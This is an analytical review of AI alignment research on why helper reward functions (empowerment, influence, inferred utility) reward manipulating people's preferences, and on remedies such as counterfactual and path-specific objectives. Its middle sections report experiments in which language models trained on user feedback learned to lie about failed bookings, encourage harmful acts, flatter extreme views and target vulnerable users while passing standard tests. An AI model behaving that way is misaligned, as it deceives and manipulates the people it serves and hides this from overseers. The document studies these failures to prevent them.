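Both versions of empowerment reward a helper for tying outcomes to signals that the person it helps doesn't mean to send. Suppose she taps her left or right foot at random while she reads. If the helper moves a chair left or right to match, she gets 1 bit of effective empowerment, because her taps determine where the chair goes. If it puts the chair where she likes it and leaves it there, she gets 0 bits, because her taps have no effect. Moving the chair to match her taps is more a nuisance than manipulation, since it changes only the chair, but it would become manipulation if the helper also encouraged her to fidget.

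Experimenters have seen only some of these routes in practice. The others follow from the formulas.

| Reward | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred utility | shift her goals to ones that are easier to satisfy | deduced |
| Inferred utility | steer her behaviour so that an easier goal seems likely | deduced |
| Influence | make her more reactive, or cut off her other sources of information | deduced |
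| Influence towards a chosen result | talk people into voting against their own side | observed in language models trained to play the Minion |
| Effective empowerment | keep her undecided | deduced |
| Empowerment, either version | tie outcomes to signals she doesn't mean | deduced, though EELMA gave agents high scores for invented commands that produced varied error messages |
| Choice | keep her away from where she wants to be | observed in the dead-end corridor |

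The corridor experiment shows that a helper can learn to work against its leader's goal. The helper obstructed the leader but couldn't have changed what the leader wanted, because it had a fixed policy. The simulated people in Yang and colleagues' grids and the program that stood in for the cook in Overcooked also had fixed policies. The second premise was false in all of these experiments as far as goals are concerned, so the absence of preference shifts in their results is no evidence that the rewards are safe.

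### Can a helper change people?

The nearest evidence about people comes from language models that weren't trained on inferred utility, influence or empowerment. It can support individual premises, but we can't use it to estimate how often a helper with one of those rewards would manipulate anyone.

There is now strong evidence for the second premise in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems moved people's ratings about 13 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and they were more persuasive than every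 group of human persuaders.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and had paid time to prepare. Before the last comparison, they also practised against the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking with the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, while talking with a professional fundraiser raised them by 7 pence.

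The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. People were also very bad at noticing inaccuracy, as the share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's feeling that the partner had lied or made things up.

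Most of this was persuasion rather than manipulation, because the AI argued openly for a position, although people weren't told whether they were talking to a machine. Covert influence also works, at least briefly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which agents with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs during everyday conversations about advice.

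The changes mostly wore off. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading protects people less when the helper is rewarded soon after the conversation, because the shift in preferences only has to last until then. A shift that lasts a year would probably take many conversations, and the experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

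### Does training find the cheaper way?

The main evidence for the fourth premise comes from models that are now far behind the best. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, chiefly one with 8 billion parameters, to earn a thumbs up from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, training made replies like those that got a thumbs up more likely and replies like those that got a thumbs down less likely. The updated model was then used for the next round.

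| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | wanted to do something harmful and liked being supported | to encourage it |
| Booking | asked for a booking that failed, and couldn't see the failure | to claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | was unsure whether to try something harmful, and enjoyed it if they did | to leave out the risks |
| Politics | asked a question that revealed their opinions | to agree, however extreme the opinion |

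The model had already had safety training and almost never gave harmful replies at first, so it had to find them by chance during training. It did so within a few rounds, and the harmful replies became more extreme as training continued. Models of up to 27 billion parameters from another family learned the same kinds of behaviour.

The booking setting comes closest to the 9-against-4 example. The model couldn't make the booking, so it couldn't earn approval by serving the user. It could claim that the booking had gone through, which left the user's wish unmet but made their feedback misleading, or it could ask whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather, which could change the wish itself. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, lying about bookings no longer earned reward, and the model switched to the subtler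 method of steering users away from making them.

In the therapy and politics settings, the model mostly told people what they already wanted to hear. This is harmful, but it does not shift their preferences. A helper that treated a user's present wishes as final would do much the same.

Williams and colleagues also varied how many of the therapy users would reward bad advice. Short descriptions of the users suggested that some were gullible and others independent. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and to treat the rest properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language then found no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples, even up to three quarters of the training data, did little to stop the behaviour but improved the test scores.

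These results support the fourth premise only if we assume the third, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies. They acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and produced no clear increase in harm. A thumbs up is also not an inferred goal, but both depend on the user's state after interacting with the model, so a reward based on either can rise because the user has changed.

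In a study with human evaluators, Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can teach a model to convince people that its wrong answers are right.

### Whether people would punish a manipulative helper

Real people can often learn from one conversation to the next, and they can often leave, but the simulated users in these experiments could do neither. Someone who discovers that a helper has misled her will stop trusting it, and the helper will then lose its reward. The useful-message argument for influence rewards is one version of this reply, and it is the best reason to think that the four premises lead to too strong a conclusion.

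Suppose the helper earns 9 a round by manipulating the woman and 4 by serving her. She notices manipulation with probability $d$ in each round, and if she notices, she leaves and the helper earns nothing more. Serving her for good is worth $4/(1-\gamma)$ and manipulating her is worth $9/(1-\gamma(1-d))$, so serving pays better when

$$d > \frac{5(1-\gamma)}{4\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, a 14 per cent chance of being caught in each round is enough to deter the helper. With a factor of 0.99, a 1.3 per cent chance is enough. With a factor of 0.5, even certain detection does not deter it, because it gains more now than it could lose later.

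This reply is strong when the helper lies about things the person being helped will check. The traveller finds out at the airport that the booking doesn't exist, and the woman who wanted A but got B because of a distorted estimate knows she didn't get what she wanted.

It fails when the helper succeeds in changing her preferences. Once she wants B, she gets it nine times in ten and is pleased with the helper, because she judges it by the preferences it gave her. The chance of her leaving is then close to zero, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the helper earns 90 by changing her preferences, compared with 40 by serving her original ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Alice asks an assistant to keep her off unhealthy food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than holding her to the diet, and by the end she is truly satisfied.

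People's ratings of real conversations fit this division. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to assess 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from a week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment*, by which they mean that a person's beliefs become less accurate, or that their value judgements or actions stop reflecting their own values. This is unrelated to empowerment measured in bits. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About 0.048 per cent of conversations showed signs that the user had come to believe something false, and 0.018 per cent showed signs that they had acted against their own values.

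A second sample contained over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Compared with the average, the share of thumbs up was as follows:

| Conversation | Share of thumbs up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | above average |
| Signs that the user had made a judgement or acted against their own values | well below average |

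People gave good ratings to conversations that had misled them and bad ratings to ones they regretted. The result in the last row is partly true by construction, because regret expressed in the conversation was one of the signs the researchers looked for. The second row is more informative. Someone who has adopted a false belief usually doesn't know it is false, so they have no reason to give a bad rating.

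Few of these conversations are clear cases of manipulation. Users typically asked for validation or a verdict and then built on what they got, and nothing in the data shows that Claude was pursuing an aim of its own. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so it can't show whether the user would have preferred a more honest reply.

Developers often train with a *preference model*, a program that learns to predict which replies people prefer, rather than on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated up to 32 replies to each and used the preference model to pick one. The replies it picked were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. This is better than the ratings alone would suggest, but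 the preference model still gave little protection on these prompts.

A long horizon can discourage manipulation, because the helper has more to lose if the woman leaves, but it can also allow kinds of influence that take time. Bob's system needed more than two steps to benefit from turning him into a conspiracy theorist, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues observe that a recommender can't make anyone addicted in a single step.

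People who notice manipulation also don't necessarily protect people who miss it. Suppose 98 people in 100 would see through the nudge and leave at once. A helper that has to treat everyone alike will serve them all, because that earns an average of 4, while nudging them all earns only 0.18. A helper that can tell the two groups apart earns 4.1 by nudging the two people who wouldn't notice and serving the rest. This pattern appeared in the experiment where 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, and the model needed only a few lines of background to identify them.

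Finally, the person has to be able to leave the helper, and leaving has to happen during training if it is to affect what the helper learns. A person who depends on a robot to get out of bed may notice everything it does and still have no alternative. Some of the users in Sharma and colleagues' study said they couldn't make decisions or get through the day without the assistant. An influence or empowerment reward normally stops when the person leaves, which gives the helper a reason to be useful, but also to make the person dependent on it.

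## Ways to remove the incentive to manipulate

In the last section's example, a woman wanted A, and her helper received a reward of 9 for making her want B but only 4 for serving the preference she already had. Researchers have proposed several reward functions that remove the advantage of changing her preferences in this way. Most do so by specifying which of her preferences count: the ones she started with, the ones she would have had without the helper, or every set she could come to have.

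### Scoring by the original preferences

The simplest proposal scores every outcome by what the person wanted before the helper did anything. If $\theta_0$ stands for her state of mind at the start, the helper maximises

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t)$$

Suppose B was worth 2 to her at first. Then

$$\text{serve: } 0.4 \times 10 = 4, \qquad \text{nudge: } 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$$

and the helper serves her. The nudge would pay only if B had been worth more than 4.44 to her beforehand, in which case she would gain from it by her original preferences too.

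The drawback is that the helper doesn't adjust when she changes her mind on her own. Suppose she tries B at a friend's house, thinks it over and decides she wants it, so B is now worth 10 to her and A is worth nothing. By her current preferences, helping her get B is worth 9, but the helper still values it at 1.8 and keeps working towards A.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the designers learn his preferences, and he later drifts away from them, the system gets the most reward by drawing him back. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because by then he will be asking for conspiracy theories again.

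This reward can still favour changing someone. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet but living as one would make him hate it. An assistant that judges outcomes by his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him working as one, although he now rates every step at −10. The assistant accepts the change in his preferences because it comes with the outcome he originally ranked highest, but it gets no reward for the change itself.

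### Learning that the learner can't steer

A helper often has to learn what someone wants while it is already acting, which gives it a chance to steer what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a learning process by the probability $P(R \mid h)$ that it assigns to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. They call the process *riggable* if the average reward function it arrives at,

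$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R\Big]$$

depends on the agent's policy $\pi$. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, which the agent can discover but not alter:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The running example is a child who asks one parent which career to follow and accepts the answer. Being a banker is easy and gives a reward of 10, while being a doctor is hard and gives a reward of 1. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child learns the same fact from either one.

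A process can also be unriggable without being uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child can't change the 50–50 odds, but the answer it gets can still depend on which parent it asks.

The main result is that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds on average if the set of possible environments is large enough. If the set is too small, an agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

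Riggable processes are worse, because Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any such process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the agent's best policy is certain to do worse than some other policy on every one of them. In the example with the disagreeing parents, suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, and gets 9 instead of 1, although asking the father would have been better under both the banker and the doctor reward functions.

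If a helper scores outcomes by whatever the woman wants at the end, its learning process is riggable, because the nudge determines what it will learn. An assistance game formally satisfies the stricter definition, but only because it assumes that her reward function is fixed and no nudge can change it.

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues suggest defining the reward counterfactually. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise what that person would have written had the agent never been switched on, it can still write in the envelope but gains nothing from it.

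The experiment used a small grid with money in one direction and a stethoscope in the other. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The ordinary learner learned its career by visiting a parent, while the counterfactual learner used the answer its mother would give. The table's scores for both learners are based on the mother's answer.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner did | Its reward | Counterfactual learner's reward |
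|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | walked to the mother first, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asked nobody and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | asked the father, who was nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying for a helper, because a helper in this position gets more reward by not asking a person what they want. The ordinary learner could predict that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked, its reward remained an even mixture of the two careers, which made the money worth 5 to it.

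The mother's answer counted as correct only because the researchers chose a default policy of visiting her. With a default of visiting the father, the same method would have changed the banker in the first row to a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, and the woman would lose much of her ability to correct the helper while it works.

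### Cutting the path through the person's preferences

A causal influence diagram can show that a helper has an incentive to control what someone wants. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses these diagrams to change the reward. It calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are one example. The helper then earns reward only for effects that don't run through the delicate part.

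In the woman's case, the delicate part is what she wants, and three routes lead from the helper's action to its reward:

$$\text{action} \to \text{what she gets} \to \text{reward} \quad \text{(kept)}$$

$$\text{action} \not\to \text{what she wants} \to \text{reward} \quad \text{(cut)}$$

$$\text{action} \to \text{what she gets} \not\to \text{what she wants} \to \text{reward} \quad \text{(cut)}$$

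The third route covers a helper that gives her B until she acquires a taste for it. The last arrow in each route stays, so her wishes still determine what an outcome is worth. To make the cuts, the designer calculates the reward from the real effects of action $a$ on everything else, $S_a$, and the preferences she would have had under some default action $\bar a$:

$$U(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(S_a,\, Z_{\bar a})\,\big]$$

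If the default is to serve her, she would still want A, and the nudge earns 1.8 as before. The two methods differ if she would have come to want B even without the nudge. Her preferences under the default then favor B, so a helper that gets her B earns 9.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate $Z_{\bar a}$: simulate a policy the designer trusts, use a rule for how such preferences usually drift, or hold the preferences at their present value. The third is a form of original-preference scoring. They also interpret the counterfactual rewards of earlier work, including the requirement that an agent can't influence its own reward learning, as versions of the first.

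In Farquhar and colleagues' first test, an agent had to reach an ice cream before it melted. A long path gave a reward of 1, and a short path gave 10 but had a person standing on it. An ordinary agent pushed the person into a river and took the short path, while an agent with the path-specific objective took the long one. However, if one of its occasional random moves knocked the person in, it took the short path. The researchers consider this a sensible response to changed circumstances. But such an agent also has no reason to pull the person out, because that would also affect the delicate part. Likewise, a helper that had accidentally shifted someone's preferences would have no reason to undo the shift.

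The second test simulated a recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent more training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unplanned side effects are also harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They know of no good way to prove that a system is stable, though one bad example can show that it isn't.

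When there is more than one step, experiments alone can't establish how much of an effect travels by each path, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate. In the recommender, preferences counted as delicate and loyalty didn't, on the grounds that a system may fairly win loyalty through good service. But users may also be loyal because they have become dependent.

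### Looking only one step ahead

A helper that ignores the future can't gain from a shift whose benefit comes later. *MONA* (2025) therefore has the agent optimise one step at a time, with an approval reward that supplies the judgement about longer-term consequences. The paper proves that this agent has a control incentive only over the state and rewards that directly follow its action, whereas an ordinary learner has one over every later state and reward. The approval is one of those immediate rewards, so the agent can still gain by manipulating whoever gives it. If the agent could nudge the woman and get her B in a single step, it would still do so, because that earns 9 instead of 4.

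A short horizon can even create an incentive to manipulate. Clickbait gets an immediate click but later erodes users' trust in the site, so it scores best in a system that counts only the next click. A long horizon can also create an incentive. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases with one irreversible shift in preferences. If a person's average reward is higher after the shift than without it, a system that goes by her current view will cause the shift once it plans far enough ahead. For example, if causing the shift reduced the system's reward by 1,000 once but raised it from 4 to 9 in every later round, the system would make up the loss after 200 rounds.

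### Eight objectives for a person who changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues then compared eight objectives for decision processes in which the person's reward function can change. The table's third column applies each objective to the woman, assuming that she would keep wanting A if the helper left her alone.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Does the helper nudge her? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
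| Real-time | hers at each moment | yes | pays for changing her |
| Final | hers at the end | yes | ignores everything she wanted before |
| Initial | hers at the start | no | locks them in |
| Natural shifts | those she would have had without the system | no | can't help her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | hers at each moment, but they must develop as they would have without the system | no | often allows only inaction |
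| Myopic | hers now, for one step | only if it pays at once | less capable, and open to clickbait |
| Privileged | one set that the designer considers correct | depends on the set | someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | every set she could come to have | depends on what she would get without help | often allows only inaction |

They compare the usual way of training language models on human ratings to the final objective, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgement.

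The paper introduces the last objective, Pareto-unambiguous desirability. A policy passes if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other beats under every set of preferences. This is the only one of the eight objectives that guarantees the system won't leave any possible version of the person worse off than if the system didn't exist.

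The test can be too permissive as well as too strict. If the woman gets nothing without help, the nudge passes because it is better than nothing by both her original preferences, which value it at 1.8, and her later ones, which value it at 9. Serving her is worth 4 by her original preferences and 0 by her later ones. This is better than the nudge by her original preferences but worse by her later ones, so the helper may choose either.

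If she has a 30 per cent chance of getting A by herself, doing nothing is worth 3 by her original preferences, and the nudge fails. But suppose that someone who wants B also values A at −1. By those preferences, doing nothing is worth −0.3 and serving her is worth −0.4, so serving her fails too. A helper that must pick one of the three can then only do nothing, because a preference she would acquire only if the helper manipulated her rules out the help she wants.

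The comparison supports the researchers' conclusion that each objective either permits unwanted influence or prevents too much. It uses small invented cases, which can show that an objective can fail but not how often it would. The researchers also assumed that the system knew exactly how the person's preferences would change, which a real helper would have to estimate as well.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, consider the last objective too conservative for real systems, and want to limit a system's influence instead of preventing it. They describe a person as having several layers of preference, from passing urges to lasting values. The system maximises its estimate of her well-being, but must keep certain quantities below set tolerances. One is the conflict between her layers, added up over time:

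$$\sum_t \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

Here $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how differently the layers would have her act. Another is how dissatisfied she is at the end, when she looks back on the whole course of events.

Tolerances avoid the all-or-nothing choice. But these two don't stop the assistant that soothed Alice's worries about her health until she was happy with fast food, because her urges and values no longer conflict and she looks back with satisfaction. Kanwal and Tran also want influence to rest on sound beliefs and stay within bounds meant to prevent manipulation, so those requirements would have to rule out what the assistant did. They present their mathematics as a sketch for others to refine, and leave open how to set the tolerances.

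### Putting a price on preference shift

A designer can also let the helper change people but subtract something when it does. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, first train a model on users' past choices to predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then reward the recommender by

$$r(u_t) + \nu_1\, r(u_0) + \nu_2\, r(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

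Each term scores the same recommended item by a different set of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and the ones they would have now if they had seen random recommendations. The third set is a proxy for how the user's preferences would have changed without a recommender. An item that appeals to the user only because the system changed their preferences scores high on the first term and low on the other two.

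They tested the method on simulated users. The table gives cumulative scores with all three terms weighted equally.

| Preferences used to value the items | Ordinary recommender | Penalised recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalised recommender gave up about 30 per cent of its engagement. Its higher sum was to be expected, because it maximised the sum directly. The left-hand column is more informative because it shows that users had come to find items highly engaging that were worth nothing to them by their initial preferences.

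Those figures come from recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves. When the researchers instead trained them on the learned model, as a company would have to, the penalised recommender still did far better, with a sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36 for the ordinary one. The learned model overestimated the ordinary recommender from the first test, giving it 8.91 instead of its true 6.33, but it ranked the recommenders correctly. The test was also favourable in that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues told the model how users choose between items and built a world in which manipulation would be rewarded.

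A penalty also lowers the score for manipulation without ruling it out. With equal weights, and assuming the woman wouldn't have changed by herself, serving her scores $4 + 4 + 4 = 12$ and nudging her scores $9 + 1.8 + 1.8 = 12.6$, so the helper still nudges her. The helper stops only if the two penalty weights add up to more than 2.27. A designer who doesn't know how much the helper could gain by changing people can't tell whether a given weight is high enough.

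The choice of reference also matters. Random recommendations still influence users, as the drift in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation showed. The equivalent reference for a household robot would be a robot that acts at random, but life with such a robot would be very different from life without one.

### Rewarding only influence that helps

An influence reward needs a different repair, because it has no term for what the modelled agent wants. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* points out that its own designers can choose whose empowerment an agent maximises, and so make it selfish or altruistic, while the influence reward offers no such choice. Jaques and colleagues suggest that agents could develop a form of empathy by simulating how their actions affect another agent's value function. One way to use such a simulation is to pay for influence only when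 it leaves the other agent better off:

$$r^k = \begin{cases} c^k & \text{if } V_j \text{ is higher than it would be on average after } k\text{'s other actions} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $c^k$ is the original influence reward and $V_j$ is the return that agent $j$ can expect.

This removes the speaker's incentive to send false alarms in the orchard example. With the original reward, an honest speaker earned 0.88 bits and one that mixed in false alarms earned 1 bit. False alarms make up a fifth of the second speaker's messages, and they now earn nothing because they send the listener to an empty orchard. The dishonest speaker therefore earns 0.8 bits, less than the honest speaker's 0.88.

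But like Wang and colleagues' *value of interaction*, this version needs the other agent's value function, so the speaker has to know that the listener likes apples and dislikes wasted trips. If the other agent is a person, the helper would again have to infer these preferences, which the original influence reward didn't require.

The restriction also fails to protect the woman if $V_j$ depends on what she currently wants. Nudging her raises her expected return from 4 to 9, so it counts as helpful influence. To rule it out, the designer has to say which of her preferences $V_j$ should use, the question the other proposals began with.

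### Which changes are legitimate

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in a person's moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from changes that it might ignore. Someone who is still working out what they think while answering questions may give later answers that reflect their views better, while someone else may simply answer inconsistently. The paper recommends modeling how preferences develop in the first case and using methods that tolerate noise in the second, and argues that a designer needs to understand what is causing the change to know which to use.

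None of the rewards in this section contains that mechanism. Suppose again that A is a cigarette and B is a walk, and that the helper openly persuades the smoker at her request. Another helper could secretly get a keen walker hooked on cigarettes, and the numbers would be the same. A rule that uses only these numbers must either allow both helpers or stop both. Original-preference scoring stops both, and real-time scoring allows both. To tell them apart, a designer has to add facts about how the preference changed, such as whether the person asked for the change or knew what the helper was doing, and decide which of those facts matter.

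Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest taking into account people's preferences about how their own preferences change, so the smoker could say in advance that she would like to prefer walking. This would settle her case, and it would protect the walker if she had said she never wanted to smoke. But a helper can influence these wishes too, and they may change for good reasons. The designer would again have to choose between what the smoker said before she met the helper and what she says now.
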